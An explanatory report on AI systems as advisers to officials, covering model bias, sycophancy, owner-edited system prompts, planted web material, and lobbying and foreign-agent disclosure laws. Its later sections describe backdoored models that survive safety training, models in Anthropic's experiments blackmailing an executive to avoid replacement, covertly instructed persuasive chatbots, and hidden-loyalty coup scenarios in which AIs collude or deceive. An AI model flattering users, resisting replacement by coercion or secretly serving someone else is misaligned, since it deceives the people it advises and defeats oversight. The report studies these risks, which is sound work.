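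The researchers had expected each model to favour its own country's companies. They attribute the opposite result to ChatGPT's training data, which included few of the negative stories that Chinese media had published about Chinese companies. An investor could have checked every fact in ChatGPT's analysis without learning about the missing stories.

Government offices could have the same problem with routine work. Carvao argues in *When federal agencies pick AI vendors they are buying different policy* that when an agency changes its AI supplier, its summaries of documents and public comments may include or leave out different things. Leaders' preference for short briefings may make the problem worse. AlgorithmWatch cites research suggesting that chatbots can become less accurate when users ask them to be concise.

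### Order and wording

People tend to favour whatever comes first, even in real decisions. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2013) found that candidates listed first in California local elections won 4–5 percentage points more often than they would have if order had no effect. Voters often know little about local candidates, so order should matter less to a minister who knows the subject well.

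Wording affects the models as well as their readers. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models' share forecasts depended on whether a share's history was given as prices or as returns. The two formats contain the same information: a share that went from $100 to $110 to $121 has risen 10% twice. The forecasts also overstated how much recent trends continue. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, the models show these biases even though they have learned the textbook concepts, and better prompts reduce the trend-following only modestly.

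Advice on war can be just as unstable. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just rerunning it, changed the models' decisions. The language of the question may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), whose full title suggests trying Japanese, investigates whether a language's cultural associations can make a model more restrained.

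AlgorithmWatch found that the name attached to an argument can also change how a model rates it. A model rated a case for nuclear power in Switzerland 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to an economic research institute at a Zurich university. When the prompt instead named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, the rating fell to 0.58, and the model called the attribution highly implausible. That doubt was justified, since the researchers had switched the names. But the argument was identical, and many people would find it more convincing from an opponent of nuclear power, who has less reason to make it.

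### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It comes partly from training, because developers reward replies that people rate highly, and people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them.

AlgorithmWatch tested how this might affect a political office. In its made-up scenario, a policy analyst preparing for a hearing in the German parliament asked a model to reply to two emails. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, which supported strong AI regulation and worried about market concentration. The other came from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, which worried that sweeping regulation would favour firms that could afford lawyers. Both offices wanted to be "evidence-based" and to acknowledge uncertainty. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation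 and Merz's office that it favoured caution, each time with medium confidence.

AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the names may have mattered little, because the two emails also expressed different worries and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The analyst would see both replies and could notice the contradiction, but each politician would see only one reply.

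In some of AlgorithmWatch's other tests, similar changes did not alter the verdict, and in others the model detected that the request presumed a particular answer. The tests were small, and AlgorithmWatch did not estimate how often such changes reverse a verdict.

In *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, published in TIME, Yarhi-Milo (2026), a political scientist who has studied how leaders judge their adversaries, warns that AI may amplify leaders' biases by "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". This apparent objectivity makes an AI flatterer more dangerous than an obvious human one. A president who knows that an aide wants a promotion can discount the aide's praise, but may see no reason to discount an AI's.

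Suppose a president thinks a plan has a 60% chance of working. If an adviser endorses 80% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, the adviser's agreement should raise that estimate to 80%. If a sycophant endorses 95% of good plans and 85% of bad ones, the sycophant's agreement should raise it only to 63%. A president who gives the sycophant's agreement the same weight as the first adviser's will wrongly conclude that the chance is 80%.

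The clearest measurements of how sycophantic AI affects people come from private life. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about a personal conflict made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. A prime minister in a dispute with a coalition partner might react the same way, although he or she would also hear the other side from the partner's allies.

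### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, or to fail to notice what it leaves out. A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 may be an example, since a chatbot's mistake about the cargo was passed from one analyst to military planners.

Expertise only partly protects people from being swayed by an AI adviser. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for all of the first 10 scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

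| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw a suggested answer alongside each scan, whereas officials can often spend days on a briefing and show it to colleagues. But a radiologist may eventually learn from a biopsy that the machine was wrong. An official who follows bad advice on industrial policy may never find out that it was bad, and so has less chance to learn when to distrust the adviser.

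Some studies do not find that people defer to AI. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc saw no sign of it in an experiment with civil servants, though their algorithm could not hold a conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested conversational advisers. Participants chose how much money to donate to charity after discussing it with a language model, discussing it with another person or having no discussion. The model shared more facts and justified its recommendations more often than the human advisers, but the three groups donated similar amounts.

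The model's recommendations may be one reason. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 trials, but its advice in conversations did not simply match this choice. People also tend to know how generous they want to be, so advice may have less effect on a donation than on a medical diagnosis or a forecast.

### Executives and the price of Nvidia

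The experiment closest to a boardroom decision involved more than 300 managers and executives, and appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT individually or to talk in small groups without it. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

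The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, and the peer group's proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while executives who talked to peers became less likely to do so.

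The researchers suggest several explanations. ChatGPT may have projected Nvidia's past rise into the future, which fits what Chen, Green and colleagues found when they tested models alone. Its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives. People in the groups heard other views and may have toned down extreme forecasts to avoid looking naive.

The experiment is a weak guide to AI advice in general. It covered only Nvidia shares, and the optimism that proved wrong over the test period might have looked wise in a month when the price soared. The version of ChatGPT used had no current market data. No group used ChatGPT and then discussed its answer, so the experiment did not test whether colleagues would have corrected it. The shift towards optimism is stronger evidence of influence than the loss of accuracy, because it does not depend on what the price did later.

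### Advice in a foreign-policy crisis

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested which foreign policy actions seven models tend to recommend. Experts wrote 400 scenarios, which the researchers turned into 66,473 questions by changing the countries involved. In the scenarios about military disputes, the models chose whether to escalate, sometimes with a threat or show of force as a middle option.

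Three models, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models tested varied their advice by country, often recommending less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If an American and a Chinese official described the same dispute to the same model, the American might therefore get more hawkish advice. Jensen and colleagues stress that such scenarios often have no objectively correct answer, so the results show leanings rather than errors. Developers have since replaced all seven models.

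More recent simulations put models in charge instead of asking them for advice. Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. All three used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly every simulation, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) cautions against extrapolating to the real world, because the simulated governments often faced a first strike or annihilation. A model that plays to win such a game may also behave differently when advising a worried president, as the model in the donation experiment did in conversation.

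Training data may be one reason models escalate. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that most models did little to calm even neutral scenarios. It suggests that scholars of international relations write more about how crises escalate than about how they end, and that models may have absorbed this emphasis, though nobody had tested the idea. Further training matters too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the model that escalated most in those early war games was the only one not trained on human feedback. It also found that two simple changes to the set-up substantially reduced escalation, so a hawkish result may not reflect a fixed trait of the model.

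### When several aides get the same answer

A leader has good reason to trust a recommendation that three aides reached separately. Suppose each aide gets a yes-or-no question right 70% of the time. When three independent aides agree, they are right 93% of the time. If all three pass on one model's answer, and that model is also right 70% of the time, their agreement adds nothing and they are still right 70% of the time. If all three pass on the model's answer only half the time and work independently otherwise, they are right 76% of the time when they agree.

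Consulting different models may not restore that independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies built them.

This seems to conflict with the crisis studies, in which models disagreed with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Models are probably more likely to agree when a standard answer dominates their training texts. For example, when people asked several chatbots how tariffs could fix trade deficits, they got much the same formula. Answers to disputed questions about war depend more on chance and wording. Three aides who asked about a naval blockade might get three different answers, which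 would at least alert the leader that the advice was unreliable.

AlgorithmWatch notes that officials in one organisation may also phrase prompts in similar ways and then judge the answers by the same assumptions. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study of models as advisers to Romanian legislators, uses "cascading bounded rationality" to describe how failures build on each other. A legislator has too little time, a model has learned from relatively little Romanian text, and whoever evaluates the advice also has limits.

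### When AI advice improves judgement

The case for AI advisers starts with the faults of human ones. *Set Up for a Fall* (Park, Westphal and Stern, 2011) found that chief executives who received more flattery and agreement thought more highly of their own strategic judgement and were less likely to change strategy when their companies performed badly. An aide who objects to a president's plan risks their career, and the president may suspect disloyalty. A language model doesn't face that risk, and a leader can ask it for the best case against a plan without starting a rumour that the plan is in trouble. Kristersson described asking a similar question, whether his government should think the complete opposite.

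AI could also widen the range of ideas. *Managing Escalation* describes the hope that models will absorb more information than people can and suggest actions without human bias or emotion, but warns that speed and lack of emotion may be weaknesses in a crisis. In Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security imagines diplomats testing crisis responses on simulated foreign leaders, like those the CIA has built for its analysts.

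There is firmer evidence that AI can improve forecasts. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast real events with the help of a language model. Some used an assistant told to follow the methods of unusually accurate forecasters, and others used one told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. A control group used a weaker model that gave no predictions. Both assistants improved accuracy by 24–28% compared with the control group. The researchers found no consistent sign that the assistants made the crowd's combined forecast worse by making people think alike.

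The Nvidia result differs partly because its executives were compared with people who had just discussed the question with colleagues, while the forecasting study's control group had only a weaker chatbot. An AI adviser might therefore help a minister who would otherwise decide alone, but help less than a good discussion with colleagues would. The type of question also mattered, because a single share's price is hard to predict over a month, and models already tend to follow trends, which a chart of a rising price makes more likely.

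The effect of an AI's advice also depends on what the user asks for. In the 2024 version of the study of ChatGPT's share forecasts, GPT-4 predicted an average return of 2.2% for the next month, which is far too optimistic, as it would compound to about 30% a year. But when the researchers asked for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, GPT-4's ranges were much better than those of executives, whose 80% ranges for the stock market had contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Asking GPT-4 for a single number would therefore have made an executive's forecast too optimistic, while asking for a range might have made the executive less overconfident.

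Another experiment found both benefits and harm among the same kind of professionals. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) had more than 750 of its consultants do creative or analytical tasks with or without GPT-4. The model helped them generate ideas and content, but consultants who used it to solve business problems performed 23% worse, Fortune (2023) reported. The researchers had deliberately chosen a problem on which GPT-4 would give a plausible wrong answer, so the 23% figure shows how much AI can hurt performance when it is wrong, not how often it is wrong. Today's models would solve many problems that GPT-4 got wrong, but users still have to recognise the models' mistakes.

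BCG also found that consultants who used GPT-4 did better work individually, but their ideas as a group were 41% less varied. A minister looking for one good proposal would still benefit, but a cabinet secretary who asked ten departments for fresh ideas might get ten polished proposals that repeat the same few ideas.

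## Could an AI adviser serve someone else's aims?

A language model can mislead a minister without anyone intending it to, because of a gap in its training data or a habit of agreeing with its user. But its advice can also be slanted to serve someone's aims. The company that runs the model can instruct it to favour certain answers, and outsiders can plant material for it to learn from or find. Training may also have given the model a goal that its developer never intended. There is good evidence that companies change their models' political answers. The evidence on planted material is mixed, and the evidence on unintended goals comes mostly from laboratory experiments.

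### The company that writes the instructions

Developers steer a chatbot partly through its system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users usually don't see. Developers can change it quickly, without retraining the model. The best-documented changes concern Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that Donald Trump reportedly consulted about Venezuela. In 2025 a user asked Grok what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, which matches Musk's own view, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

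The New York Times tested such changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes Grok's responses when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May 2025 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media", and by 6 July xAI had told it to be "politically incorrect". Grok then answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the 41 questions, so the instructions probably caused the shift.

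xAI's control was far from complete. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half the questions but left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to a passage from the Times quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). After xAI told it to be "politically incorrect", Grok also praised Hitler, and the company had to apologise. Somebody who wanted to slant advice secretly would avoid such a sweeping instruction. Another change that month told Grok to assume that some media information is biased, Fortune (2025) reported. An instruction about which sources to distrust can affect answers on subjects it never mentions.

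Someone other than the owner can slant a model. In May 2025, an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI disabled the change. A slant may also not be visible in the system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that allowed the model to pursue a "non-partisan viewpoint" when a user demanded a partisan answer. Yet Grok 4 often looked up Elon Musk's position before answering, according to AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025).

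If a model's answers favor its owner's side, that does not prove the owner ordered it. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models to name the candidate a voter should choose in each of 479 American races, three times per race. Among answers that named a major-party candidate, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111, according to 林 (2026) in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. Each model also refused more than 300 times. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Both companies' chat apps refused to answer the same question.

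Grok's choices may have come largely from the web pages it found. Its searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. But Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also found extra hidden instructions in some Grok queries, so the searches may not fully explain its choices.

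Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, tested the owner's influence more directly. They compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes. Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but it also moved the most liberal politicians' biographies to the left. The Republican shift alone would look like favouritism. However, biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 showed no detectable extra shift compared with those of Republicans in similar races. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters.

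It can also be impossible to check an AI adviser's behaviour after the fact. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a 2026 audit, tested Grok on abortion in February and again in July. The earlier model took a position in at most 8% of its first answers, while the later one did so for 34% of strongly liberal users. The data do not show why, and the earlier model is no longer available to test. An inquiry into advice that a minister received from that model in February would be unable to test it either.

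Politicians on both sides worry about this kind of control. JD Vance, the US vice-president, says that the people who build AI will push their politics into its answers. Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance seems to exempt Musk, the one owner caught doing this. Under a US government contract, every federal agency can get Grok for $0.42 until March 2027, according to Public Citizen's *OMB Urged (Again) to Suspend Federal Use of Grok AI*. All the documented changes affected Grok's public answers. Nobody has shown that xAI or any other company slanted its AI's advice to a particular official.

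### Material planted by outsiders

An outsider who cannot change a model's instructions can try to influence it by planting material that may enter its training data or that it may retrieve from the web while answering.

The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages and attract few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that the articles were meant for AI models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

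*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a small test of four chatbots, found much less disinformation. Only 5% of answers repeated it and 8% cited Pravda sites, mostly in reply to narrow questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. The questions probably explain much of the difference, because NewsGuard's included leading questions and requests from imaginary users who wanted to spread the claims.

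If planted material works mainly where few other sources exist, a minister is fairly safe asking about a famous war but less safe asking about a port concession in a small country. Officials decide many matters just as obscure. However, both tests are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

An AI adviser can take in biased material without anyone tricking it. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented profiles of Japanese voters and collected 36,300 recommendations among eleven parties. Stanford FSI reports that a model could retrieve articles from the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, and class the paper as news media, so the party's material influenced its recommendations. Letting a model search X pushed recommendations further left, though the researchers had expected the opposite from American experience. Outsiders who plant material may find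 its effects just as hard to predict.

Slanted material can also pass from one company's model to another's. Koch and Posztos cite a count in which AI systems had referenced Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026. An official who avoids Grok may still get answers that draw on Grok's text in Grokipedia.

A compromised AI adviser could do more harm on a secret government network. On 15 March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about his department's reported decision to allow Grok on classified systems. She quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report in which people who had reviewed Grok for the government said it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning", the corruption of a model's underlying data with manipulated or false material. She also cited a classified National Security Agency review that found security concerns particular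 to Grok, and asked what safeguards would protect the model from such attacks.

Her evidence is second-hand, and the existence of a weakness doesn't prove that anyone has exploited it. But journalists and academics discovered the changes in the public Grok by asking it questions, which they can't do on a classified network. If someone poisoned the version on that network, only the department and its contractors could notice.

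### Goals that nobody chose

Developers train models by rewarding behaviour, so a model may learn to do whatever earned the reward instead of what its developer wanted. Sycophancy is a familiar example. A worse case would be a model that pursued its own goal and hid it from the people it advised.

Experiments suggest that such a goal could survive ordinary safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers led by Anthropic gave models hidden harmful behaviours, and standard training often failed to remove them. The study did not show that such behaviours arise by themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models from several developers in fictional companies, where some blackmailed an executive when they faced replacement. Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, and the researchers had left the models few other ways to reach their goals. Anthropic knew of no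 such case in real use, and nobody has publicly documented an AI adviser secretly steering an official for reasons of its own.

### Do people follow an adviser with a hidden aim?

Slanted advice matters only if people follow it, whatever the source of the slant. Researchers tested whether people do in an experiment with 233 participants, approved by the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read three everyday problems about either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional troubles, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Every problem came with four possible answers, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the answers, discussed them with an AI model for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

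Some participants got a neutral model, others got one with secret instructions to promote a particular harmful answer, and a third group got one with both secret instructions and a list of established psychological tactics. For purchases, the odds that a participant would end up rating the promoted answer above the good one were 5.24 times as high with the secretly instructed model as with the neutral one, and 7.96 times as high when the model also had the tactics. For emotional problems, the odds were 5.52 and 5.71 times as high.

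Odds ratios sound larger than the changes they describe. If 10% of people preferred the harmful answer after talking to the neutral model, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that share to 37%, and one of 7.96 to 47%. The researchers found no clear evidence that the tactics helped overall. A bare instruction to promote one option produced most of the effect, so slanting an adviser takes little expertise.

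Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested a task closer to a public official's work in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 Americans, split about evenly between Democrats and Republicans, to play a mayor dividing money among four services. Each participant proposed a budget, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and then submitted a final budget. Nobody told them that the model might be biased. Budgets changed most when the model's bias was opposed to the participant's party.

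| Average change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In each case, about 8% of the budget moved from one pair of services to the other. The biased models could have changed a mayor's budget without making any claim the mayor disagreed with. They used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral model, but the conservative one emphasized citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one emphasized fairness and vulnerable residents.

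In a second task, participants asked the models about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriages, which are harder to end than ordinary ones. In five of eight comparisons, a biased model moved opinions significantly further in the direction of its bias than the neutral model did.

Noticing the bias seemed to offer little protection. Fisher and colleagues found that 54% of participants with a biased model recognised the bias, but there was no significant difference between their changes and everyone else's. The sample may have been too small to reveal one. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly less affected, but the evidence was weak.

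### From invented choices to real ones

None of these participants had to live with their choices. Someone choosing an imaginary fitness tracker has no reason to argue with an AI adviser, whereas a real mayor would have to deal with teachers angered by a decision. The results show that an adviser with a hidden aim can influence people who have little at stake, but the effect on officials may be larger or smaller.

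Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested whether the effect survives when choices cost money. Participants first decided how much to invest in each period, then chose between two providers of funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final value. For each payment:

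*final value = (payment − commission) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index*

Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a final fee of 4%, while B charges 3 and 1%. Before any growth, someone who pays in 100 keeps 95.04 with A (99 × 0.96) and 96.03 with B (97 × 0.99). B is therefore better for this payment however the market moves, while A is always better for payments below 67. Because the correct choice depends only on arithmetic, the researchers could tell when advice had led someone into a mistake.

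In an experiment reported by the University of Bayreuth (2026), participants earned more if they chose well. Even so, a chatbot told to promote the better provider raised the share who chose it by 23.6 percentage points compared with no advice, and one told to promote the worse provider lowered that share by 29.3 points. People without professional training, paid to give the same biased advice, were less effective than the chatbot. Professional financial advisers were more effective than the untrained people, but still less effective than the chatbot. In another version, telling participants that the chatbot came from their bank, which had an interest in their choice, made no detectable difference.

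Experiments that pay members of the public small sums differ greatly from a minister's decision, because officials have staff who can redo the arithmetic. But a political decision rarely has one provably correct answer, which makes bad advice harder to expose. In the eight-week experiment, a chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy had almost no effect, perhaps because the subject seldom came up. In the payment experiments, people brought the decision itself to the model, as a minister does when asking an AI adviser to review a draft budget.

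### Hidden loyalties

An AI adviser has a hidden loyalty if it is secretly disposed to serve someone other than its user. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) treat this as one of the main dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. They point out that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did these people's work and obeyed a small group would remove this check.

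A chief executive or other insider at a leading developer could secretly build such loyalty into a model. If AI systems then did much of the developer's research, they could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Governments and armed forces might adopt these later models because they performed well and passed their tests. The models could behave normally for years and act on their hidden loyalty only at critical moments.

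The argument depends on whether insiders could hide the work from colleagues and whether tests would detect the result. The xAI employee's edit came to light quickly because Grok repeated it in public, but a loyalty that rarely affected a model's answers would be harder to catch. If a model slanted one answer in a thousand, someone who checked 100 answers at random would have less than a 10% chance of seeing a slanted one, and might not recognise it. The report is about what more capable systems could make possible, and no such plot is known.

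An AI with a hidden loyalty could also do damage well short of a coup. In the online scenario, a politician's AI spends a month building a false case against a longtime aide. It could be serving a foreign state that had tampered with its training, or a goal of its own. A commenter compared such an AI to human technical advisers, who are often biased without being extremely persuasive, but made an exception for a crisis so complicated that leaders could not follow it even with help from rival advisers, and so dangerous that the simple default choices would be catastrophic. The scenario's author replied that an AI the politician trusted might not need to be especially persuasive, and that a biased human adviser has trouble influencing many decision-makers at once. The commenter accepted that leaders would be tempted to defer to very capable systems on every question of strategy, but thought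 "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how capable an AI would have to be to pose this danger.

A rival AI might expose the lie, as a rival expert can. The scenario's author doubts that leaders can count on this, because the second model might collude with the first or never receive the evidence. With today's models, a better safeguard may be that many people use the same one. If a company slanted its model's answers for every user, as xAI did, thousands of people could notice. If it slanted them only for one minister's account, perhaps only the minister's staff could.

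## Which laws reach AI-mediated influence on officials?

A minister's staff could judge a slanted AI adviser more easily if someone had to disclose whose interests it served. Lobbying and foreign-agent laws require this kind of disclosure from people and companies. Most of these laws predate chatbots, so the duty to disclose usually depends on a relationship, such as payment by a client or direction by a foreign government, regardless of the tool used to deliver the message.

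Three hypothetical cases illustrate how far the laws reach. In the first, a foreign ministry pays a firm to email legislators' staff using an AI agent (a language model that can carry out tasks by itself). In the second, a company offers officials a free policy chatbot that quietly favours the company's interests. In the third, a state plants web pages so that chatbots will repeat its position.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

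The main American law on ordinary lobbying is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. It defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. The individual must also spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about matters such as legislation, regulations, government contracts or Senate-confirmed appointments. Covered officials include the president, members of Congress and their staff, but not most career civil servants.

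According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbying firm need not register for a client that, in a quarter, pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying, nor must an organisation with its own lobbyists register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in that period. Anyone above these limits has 45 days to register.

An AI agent is not an individual, so it can't be a lobbyist, and the duty to register depends on the people who run it. The time they spend on preparation and research counts as lobbying, but AI can reduce that time. Suppose a consultant spends 40 hours a quarter writing to congressional staff for a drug company and 60 hours on other work for it. Lobbying takes up 40% of the consultant's time, which is above the 20% threshold, so the consultant is a lobbyist. If an AI agent sends the same emails with five hours of supervision, the share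 falls to 5/65, or about 8%, and the consultant is no longer a lobbyist. A firm with no other lobbyist working for that client then need not register, even though congressional staff receive just as many emails. The consultant could spend almost 15 hours supervising the agent and still stay below the threshold.

The Act's definition of a contact also excludes, among other things, material that the sender makes available to the public, comments in public proceedings, and written answers to an official's request for specific information. The exclusion for written answers made sense when an aide might ask a trade association for a statistic, but nearly everything a chatbot writes is an answer to a request.

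### Acting for a foreign state

Congress passed the *Foreign Agents Registration Act* (FARA) in 1938 to expose propaganda. It applies to anyone who acts for a "foreign principal" and does certain kinds of work within the United States, such as representing the principal before officials, serving as its publicity agent or engaging in political activities. The principal can be a foreign government, political party, company or individual. Acting at its request can be enough, even without payment or a contract. Political activities include anything meant to influence American officials, or any section of the public, on US policy or a foreign government's interests.

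Agents must register before they start work and disclose their contracts, payments and activities. They must also label their materials with a conspicuous statement that names the foreign principal. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although breaking the labelling rule alone is a lesser offence.

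FARA exempts diplomats, some legal work, and academic or religious activity that isn't political. Someone who lobbies for a foreign company can usually register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, which requires less detail. Anyone whose work mainly benefits a foreign government or political party can't use this option. Another exemption covers agents of countries whose defence the president deems vital to US defence, but no country currently has that status.

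Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme took effect on 1 July 2025 under the National Security Act 2023. Anyone a foreign power directs to carry out or arrange political influence activities in the UK must register within 28 days of the agreement. These activities include communicating with ministers, MPs and other listed office-holders to influence a political decision, and paying people for the same purpose. They also include public communications, unless it is reasonably clear that these come from the foreign power. A stricter tier, which applied to Russia and Iran at launch, covers almost any activity that a listed state directs. Failing to register can bring up to two years in prison, or five under the stricter tier.

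The scheme covers foreign governing parties as well as governments, so it would apply to the kind of work MI5 accused Christine Lee of doing for the Chinese Communist Party. It doesn't cover foreign companies unless a foreign power directs them.

The European Union's Transparency Register covers a wider range of work but has weaker sanctions. It is based on a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, and covers activities meant to influence their policies or decisions, including communication campaigns and position papers. Lobbyists must register before doing certain things, such as meeting a commissioner, but someone who only sends emails can legally stay off the register. The register doesn't cover foreign governments acting through their embassies, but it does cover the intermediaries they hire.

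In December 2023 the Commission proposed a directive that would go further. Anyone providing lobbying services for a country outside the EU would have to join a national register, keep records and disclose what they were paid. Breaches would bring administrative fines rather than prison.

### Who would have to register in the three cases?

| Case | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
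|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign ministry pays a firm whose AI agent emails legislators' staff | The firm, under FARA | The firm, if it is trying to influence MPs | The firm, but only if it also wants access such as meetings with commissioners |
| A company's free chatbot favours its maker | Probably nobody | Nobody, unless a foreign power directs it | The company, but only if it also wants such access |
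| A state plants web pages for chatbots to repeat | Nobody, if its own staff do it from abroad; any American firm it hires | Anyone it directs to do this in the UK, unless the pages make their source clear | A firm it hires, but only if the firm also wants such access |

The foreign ministry's firm is the easiest case. FARA applies because the firm is approaching officials for a foreign government, however much of the writing the AI agent does. Employees who run the agent would also file short statements about themselves. Each email should carry the label, but the firm must file copies only of materials in print or in a form suited to reaching two or more people. It might argue that 10,000 individually worded emails are private letters, in which case the public file could contain none of them. A firm that worked entirely from abroad could also argue that it did nothing within the United States.

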